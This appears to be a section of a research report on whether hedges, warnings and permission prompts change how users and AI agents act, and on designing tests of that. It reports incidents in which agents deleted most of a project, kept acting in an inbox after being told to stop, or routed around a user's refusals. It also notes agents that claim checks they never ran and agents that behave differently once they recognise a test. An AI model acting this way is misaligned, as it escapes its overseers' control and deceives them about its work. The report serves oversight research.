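People treat a plain statement as a confident one, and this is the finding most likely to apply to closing reports. A user who reads "European sales came to €14 billion" will probably take the figure as settled. Reading "a page marked as unconfirmed gives €14 billion" should make at least some users hesitate. The size of the effect is much harder to predict because the experiments differ from long tasks in several important ways.

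In the experiments, people asked or were given a question, and the hedge was about the answer. The heat-pump agent's user instead asked for a market report and may never have thought about where the sales figure came from. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people using an AI advisor are usually trying to complete a task, not to judge whether each statement is true. They may skim past a hedge on page 12 that they would have noticed in a two-line answer.

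Checking a figure in a long report takes more work than checking a chatbot's answer. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) contrasts chatbots with older decision aids, where people accepted or overrode a single recommendation and often had no way to check it. Chatbot users can compare an answer with another source or ask again. Users of a long report can do this too, but they first have to find the right page among dozens of sources and, if the figure is wrong, correct everything the agent calculated from it. If hedges help mainly by prompting people to check, as the medical experiment suggests, they will help less when checking takes this much work. A caveat in a closing report should therefore link to the source and name the results that depend on the doubtful figure, such as next year's forecast.

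A standing disclaimer is even less useful in a report with many claims. If two of 100 figures are wrong, a user who takes "some figures may be wrong" seriously has to check all 100 to find them. If the agent instead flags five figures, including both wrong ones, the user has to check only five. If the agent hedged half of the figures, as in the medical experiment, the user would have to check 50.

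Users of agents also rarely get the feedback that taught the trivia players how far to trust the AI's wording. In four experiments on conversations with AI assistants, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to an assistant's quality only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. If nobody discovers that the €14 billion figure was wrong, the user has no reason to read the agent's next report more carefully.

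## How people supervise agents and answer permission prompts

Someone working alongside an agent may see a failed test, a log of forty steps and dozens of permission requests in one afternoon, while someone reading a single chatbot answer sees one hedge at most. The person working with the agent can also still stop it before it finishes. Researchers have mostly studied programmers in this role, partly because they can check objectively whether code works.

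### Silent defects and failing checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build six small Python functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two functions. For two others, its code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and for the last two, its code visibly failed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

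One function was supposed to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17%, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

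Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether people had dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes where they had not. But repairing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes are partly a result of finding it.

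Most people checked the agent's work, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required check. The table shows how much they checked.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
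| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The most common problem was a check that could not have exposed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, people had the evidence in front of them but missed it, much as an agent can fail to use a caveat in its context window.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted, and they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The feedback probably helped, but participants had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group without feedback. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09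 after).

#### Why people respond to a failing check

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures. They give no detection rate, but it would mean little because participants could not hand over their code until the checks passed.

Unlike a standing disclaimer, a failing check appears only when something is wrong, so people know which piece of work to examine. In this experiment, the check also came with a comment that identified the problem while the participant could still fix the code. But the rule against handing over failing code made the check binding, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have acted on the same message if they could have dismissed it.

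Passing tests can give people false confidence. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct when the tests passed. In this experiment, both correct code and silently defective code passed, so the tests could not distinguish the two.

The researchers expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task. Overall, it made almost no difference. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round, and 40% when it came after. (By the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure, which blurs this comparison.)

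The timing may matter more. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. That one success may have made them relax, as people described in the researchers' earlier interviews. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. The second group had only six people, and the overall rate of 40% implies 14 fixed defects, while these two groups account for 13. If the missing one belongs to the second group, that group's total doubles to 2 of 11.

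### Finding errors faster, with misplaced confidence

A user can read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that displays a web-browsing agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

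In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those six attempts noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary designs, so the rates are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan but omit the mistake the agent made while carrying it out.

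For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, linked each one to the evidence, and listed the agent's assumptions. The researchers prepared all of this by hand and followed the agent's own account even where it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met got a green tick. Twelve new participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, with this interface and with the ordinary record.

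| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

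The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface and accepted the other 11. With the new interface, the small gain in accuracy seems to have come from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They were also more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

Twelve participants are enough to reveal problems in a design, such as a green tick that repeats the agent's mistake, but too few to measure most effects. Comparing two scores from each of 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed includes no change. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and its calculation treats the judgements as independent although the same people made several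 of them.

The result is still worth testing in a larger study because it has a plausible cause. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have made people more confident, and one participant complained that a tick looked 100% certain. A tick beside "European sales figure found" could similarly reassure the reader of a market report, even if the page marks the figure as unconfirmed.

### Permission prompts as repeated warnings

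A permission prompt is a message from the harness asking the user to approve an action, such as deleting a file or running a command, before the agent takes it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts.

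Most of those prompts are for harmless actions. A user who reads the first twenty and finds nothing wrong has some reason to read the next one less carefully. The same can happen with standing disclaimers.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. People probably overstate their care in surveys like this, so they may be less careful than these figures suggest.

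Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. They connect this with approval fatigue, in which people give requests less and less thought because there are so many. The percentage alone doesn't establish fatigue, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. A better measure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse.

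Fatigue is a good reason to ask less often, but the size of the benefit depends on how quickly attention falls. Suppose a user has a 95% chance of reading the first prompt, this chance falls by 3% of its value with each further prompt, and one harmful request is equally likely to come at any point. With 60 prompts, the user has a 44% chance of reading the harmful one. With ten, the chance is 83%, provided that the harness still asks about the harmful action. These rates are assumptions, and neither survey measured such a decline. If people instead skim routine requests and read risky ones, cutting the routine ones would help less. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

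#### What incident reports add

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the permission prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one case, a user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

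These counts don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people post about disasters but seldom about uneventful sessions, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also ran with automatic approval. Only 158 of the reports were incidents with confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Reports often had several causes. The harness's failures contributed to 218 and the model's mistakes to 168, so user review was the least common of the three causes.

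Uninformative prompts are a different problem from fatigue, because a user can read every word of one and still approve something harmful. Suppose an agent asks to run an ordinary command that builds a program, and one of the program's components contains malicious code. The prompt shows the build command but not that the component will read the user's private login key. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example in which the user approves running a setup script and thereby authorises whatever it contains. In both cases, the user would have to inspect the code to know what they were approving.

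### Carelessness or a change of strategy

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found some support for the view that automatic approval is careless. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

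Developers who knew of dangers weren't more cautious either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it isn't fully explained by heavy users both hearing about more incidents and approving more requests.

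Anthropic's usage data, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues describe as covering millions of Claude Code sessions, can be interpreted more favourably. More experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped judging every small action and started watching the direction of the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be a better use of limited attention than reading sixty prompts.

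Many survey respondents said they supervise agents this way. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and about half said they set limits before the agent started.

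When users switch to automatic approval, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request and have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions would therefore increase somewhat even if people were no more watchful, so an increase does not prove better supervision.

The developer survey also gives a reason to doubt that people who granted more autonomy were moving their effort elsewhere. If they were, one might expect them to use more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Wu, Wermke and colleagues compared autonomy in different kinds of work with the use of different safeguards and found no significant association in any of 110 comparisons. Greater autonomy was associated with less scrutiny of permission requests in 48 of 77 comparisons. These are associations between self-reports, so they don't rule out a sensible change of strategy.

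Automatic approval with close watching makes more sense when the user can undo whatever the agent does before anyone notices. A user who interrupts an agent that is drifting towards an overcomplicated design loses only a few minutes. Interrupting comes too late once an agent has sent an email or exposed a password, and it can also fail, as when Summer Yue's agent carried on in her inbox after she told it to stop. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, the harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

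### Workload and time pressure

Supervising agents can be demanding even when they reduce the overall workload. In the developer survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half the respondents reported both. The hardest activities included understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

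More information can add to this load. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or stopped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In the same survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions, which is useful when something has gone wrong even if nobody reads it every day.

People say deadlines make the problem worse. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read none of the generated code and shipped it once a test worked. Another complained that a prompt every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Seventy percent said they supervised important or risky work more closely.

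Neither survey varied time pressure, so they can't show how much it reduces checking. The laboratory results don't show this either. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said they made less effort because the tasks seemed low-stakes, which suggests that people might catch more defects in important work. But participants also reviewed only one small function at a time, with no other work competing for their attention, which may have made defects easier to catch.

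### Designs with fewer or more informative prompts

Some designs try to protect the user without asking about every command. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs commands freely, and the changes do not yet affect the real files.
2. After each command, the agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier state if something went wrong.
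3. If a command tries to read or change a sensitive file that no existing rule covers, the user gets a prompt with the file's location and the type of access.
4. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes and accepts or rejects them.

The prompt in step 3 is more informative than one that shows only a build command, because it shows the attempt to read a private key. It also has to appear before the action, because reading a secret can't be undone.

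On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup (99%) and needed fewer user interactions. On 11 tasks with hidden damaging effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in the separate area where the user could still reject them. Safety in practice therefore depends on the final review, and a reviewer facing a long list of changes may approve a harmful one that looks plausible, as many participants did with silent defects.

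Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model. Participants had set most rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. So asking at the right moment is not enough if the person doesn't see why the action is a problem.

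In a study by Zhou and colleagues, also described by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished work. Confirming early can stop one mistake from spoiling everything after it, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

Better information might help people decide. In the developer survey, respondents who inspected diffs (displays of the exact changes to a file) were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. But careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs, so this is weak evidence that adding diffs to prompts would help. Salerno and colleagues recommend, but did not test, prompts that show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when the user can't.

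They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A harness that learns from past decisions could stop asking because a user always clicks "allow", even if the user was only tired or in a hurry. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with "always allow" buttons, which keep expanding the agent's permissions with nothing to reduce them later.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals. A prompt could let users choose between refusing one command and refusing anything that serves the same purpose.

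For the heat-pump report, these results suggest showing a prompt before the agent emails the client, but not before each web search. The prompt could state that the email cannot be recalled and that the source marks the report's figure for European sales, €14 billion, as unconfirmed. The user would then see the caveat in time to change what the client receives. None of these studies tested a prompt that includes a caveat about the content of the work, so it is unknown how many users would stop to check the figure.

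## Designing a test of whether a warning is acted on

To test whether a warning works, an evaluator has to measure what the agent or user does after receiving it. Agent evaluations more often measure the signal itself, such as whether a confidence score is accurate. Two evaluations from 2026 illustrate the difference.

### Measuring the signal

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on airline customer-service tasks and on GAIA, the question set for general-purpose assistants. Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

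- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task five times.
- Robustness: how much accuracy it keeps when the researchers reword the request, change data formats or make tools fail.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and ranks successes above failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

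Overall reliability, which leaves out the safety measures, improved only a little over two years of model releases. There were moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on GAIA. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also better at ranking successes above failures on customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

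The agents stated their confidence only after finishing, so they had no later step in which to act on it. Rabanser and colleagues leave the effect of stated confidence on users' trust to future research. Their fault test comes closer to measuring whether agents act on warnings, because an error message is a kind of warning. Most models scored near the maximum on this test, but they may have seen few errors. In the paper's pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, and the software then makes up to three attempts to recover before it returns an error. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

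Lin and colleagues' protocol, Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE), measures calibration at checkpoints during the run. In their tests of four models, pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. Suppose agents that state 80% confidence at step 5 succeed 90% of the time, while an equal number that state it at step 40 succeed 70% of the time. Pooled, they succeed 80% of the time and look perfectly calibrated, but the confidence stated at step 40 would mislead a user.

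Lin and colleagues also define an "intervention advantage", which concerns whether acting differently at a given point would change the outcome. That is closer to what a user needs to know, but TC-ECE doesn't measure it. Both evaluations test the quality of the signal but not whether anyone acts on it, so an agent with accurate scores would do equally well whether those scores prevented errors or nobody read them.

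### Four cells

A test of whether a warning is acted on needs both correct and incorrect content, each presented with and without a warning. The table shows how often three imaginary agents would use the content in each of these four conditions.

| Content | Warning | Agent that ignores warnings | Agent that rejects anything flagged | Agent that checks anything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | 75% | 75% | 75% |
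| Wrong | Yes | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Right | No | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Right | Yes | 95% | 10% | 93% |

Without the first row, the evaluator can't tell an agent that heeds warnings from one that finds errors by itself. Without the second, the test can measure the harm from false alarms but not the benefit of true ones. The third row shows whether an agent that rejects correct content does so because of the warning or would have rejected it anyway. Without the last row, the second and third agents look identical, and the evaluator would mistake indiscriminate distrust for good judgement.

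The difference between the warning's effect on wrong content and its effect on right content can summarise the pattern. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives 0 points for the first agent, −20 for the second and 63 for the third.

The evaluator should assign warnings at random, so that flagged and unflagged items are otherwise alike. Random warnings are less informative than real ones, so the evaluator has to weight the results for each combination of conditions by how often it would occur in practice. Human participants shouldn't see so many false alarms that they learn to ignore the warning during the test.

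### A label that flags 250 of 1,000 results

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tool returns, 200 of them wrong, and a reliability label flags 250.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Right | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

If the agent checked all 250 flagged returns and its checks were perfect, 50 errors would remain, and 100 of the checks would be on correct returns. Checking 250 returns at random would leave about 150 errors, so the label is a useful guide to which returns to check.

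Real agents may respond much less to the label. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted 74.9% of false search results labelled "High" and 70.3% of those labelled "Low". If, for illustration, an agent adopted unflagged errors at the first rate and flagged errors at the second, it would adopt about 150 of the 200 errors without the label and about 143 with it. The label would therefore prevent about 7 errors, whereas verifying everything flagged would prevent about 112. Measuring the label's accuracy would not reveal this difference, because the label is equally accurate in both cases.

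Even those 7 may not be a net gain. If the label also reduced the use of correct returns by 4.6 percentage points, the agent would lose about 5 of the 100 flagged correct returns. At 6.9 points, the losses would cancel the gain, assuming that losing a correct return is as bad as adopting an error. Yang and colleagues labelled only false results, so their experiment can't show whether the agents became more discerning or just more suspicious of anything labelled "Low".

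Detecting a difference of 4.6 points also takes a large test. An evaluator would need about 1,470 flagged errors and as many unflagged ones for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, assuming all the errors were independent. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are not independent, so a few long runs provide less evidence than the number of tool returns suggests. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the test more efficient. When Yang and colleagues compared matched questions across six models, the difference between "High" and "Low" was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 5.9.

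### What to record in each run

For the note on heat-pump sales, the evaluator would need to answer five questions:

1. Were the words "figure unconfirmed" still in the agent's context when it wrote the sales section?
2. Did the agent mention them in its reasoning or draft?
3. Did it stop, verify the figure, ask the user or proceed?
4. What did the user learn about the doubt?
5. How many extra tool calls, minutes and questions did the response cost, and did the agent discard any correct figures?

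Shi and colleagues also include retrying the step and sending the work elsewhere as responses to a doubtful result. Whichever categories the evaluator uses, they should count a check only if it appears in the log, because agents sometimes claim checks they never made.

A test that looks only at the final action can wrongly conclude that a warning was heeded or that it was ignored. Suppose three agents all leave the €14 billion figure out of the market report. One read the warning and found a conflicting source, another lost the whole page when it was summarized, and the third ran out of time before it reached the sales section. Only the first heeded the warning. Similarly, in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, some executors avoided the forbidden action even though the handoff had weakened the restriction.

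A test that records only whether an agent used a doubtful figure would not show whether it also told the user about the doubt. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, Muse-Glimmer-30B warned the user in 53.3% of the answers in which it adopted false content. It gave about two-thirds of all the warnings in the search and calculation tests, and without it the overall warning rate falls from 4.2% to 1.5%.

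The evaluator also needs to know whether the agent received the wrong content. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to compare search results with its own knowledge, the rate at which it adopted planted false answers appeared to fall from 72.0% to 56.1%. But the two rates covered different sets of questions, because the agent writes its own searches and doesn't always receive the planted answer. On the 316 questions where it received the false answer both with and without the instruction, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from 85 questions where it received the false answer only when given the instruction, and adopted it 13 times.

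### Controls

Any extra field in a tool return may prompt an agent to look again, so Zhao and colleagues also tested random numbers. To control for this in a test of labels, the evaluator could shuffle them or add a neutral field of the same length, such as the retrieval date.

A test that tells agents to pay attention to the warning needs to control for the effect of that instruction. When Yang and colleagues attached labels without such an instruction, agents adopted 73.8% of the false results labelled "Low" and 74.6% of those labelled "High", and no label had a statistically significant average effect. To separate the label's effect from the instruction's, an evaluator could include the instruction in every condition and vary only the label.

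How the content reaches the model can matter even more. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same kind of false result in the request. For search results, the two rates were similar (75.4% and 77.4%). So an evaluator who pastes a result and its warning into a single prompt may misjudge how an agent behaves when it uses tools.

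The planted errors also have to be believable, because a warning can make little difference if agents already reject the error without it. Across 14 models, agents adopted 68.0% of plausible false search results but only 12.6% of answers borrowed from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

The length of the context and the position of the warning need separate tests. To vary the length without changing the distance between the warning and the sales figure, the evaluator can put filler before the page with the figure, as Hadeliya and colleagues did with their tasks. The evaluator can test position by putting the same warning beside the figure, at the top of the page or in the user's request.

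Each version needs all four cells, because a long context can also make an agent worse at using correct content. Three lengths, three positions and four cells make 36 conditions, which would require about 53,000 independent observations at the sample size above. A more practical plan is to run all four cells at the shortest and longest lengths and test the other combinations only if the results differ.

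### Checking the judges and the answer key

Evaluators usually need a judge model to classify this many answers, and the judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three human annotators on 200 search runs, and the two agreed on adoption 98.5% of the time. Agreement was high partly because the annotators found an adopted error in only 31 runs. A judge that never reported an adoption would have agreed with them 84.5% of the time. The actual judge found 28 of the 31, or 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 97%.

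Missed adoptions distort the result most when the judge misses a larger share of them in one cell than in another. Suppose it finds 95% of adoptions when there is no warning but only 90% when there is one, perhaps because warned agents hedge more and their answers are harder to classify. The 4.6-point difference in the label example would then appear to be 7.9 points. The human check should therefore include answers from all four cells, with each answer's cell hidden from both the annotators and the judge.

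It is harder to judge whether an agent noticed a problem than whether it used a wrong answer. A second judge agreed with the human majority 87.8% of the time when assessing the reasoning of two Qwen models. The annotators found no conflict in about one in six of the cases where this judge reported one.

The answer key needs checking as well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked better calibrated on the 26 than on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. In a test of warnings, a faulty key could mark a correct figure as wrong, and the test would then count an agent that used it as overreliant.

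### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may act on warnings during the test and ignore them in ordinary work. The evaluator can make the test harder to recognise by planting only a few errors among many genuine results, and by copying the wording and placement of warnings from real pages. A field reading "Reliability: Low" on every search result would be a strong clue that the task is a test if the agent's usual search tool has no such field.

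After the runs, the evaluator can look for mentions of testing in the agent's reasoning, or show the records to another copy of the model and ask whether they came from a test. The second method also needs records of real work, because without them a model that always answers "test" would seem able to recognize tests.

Dropping the runs in which the agent mentioned being tested could bias the result, because the agents most likely to notice an artificial page may also be the most likely to notice a caveat. It is better to report the warning's effect both with and without those runs. The evaluator can also run a more realistic version of the same tasks, such as one that uses records from real sessions. If the warning has a smaller effect in that version, the smaller estimate is probably the better guide to ordinary work.
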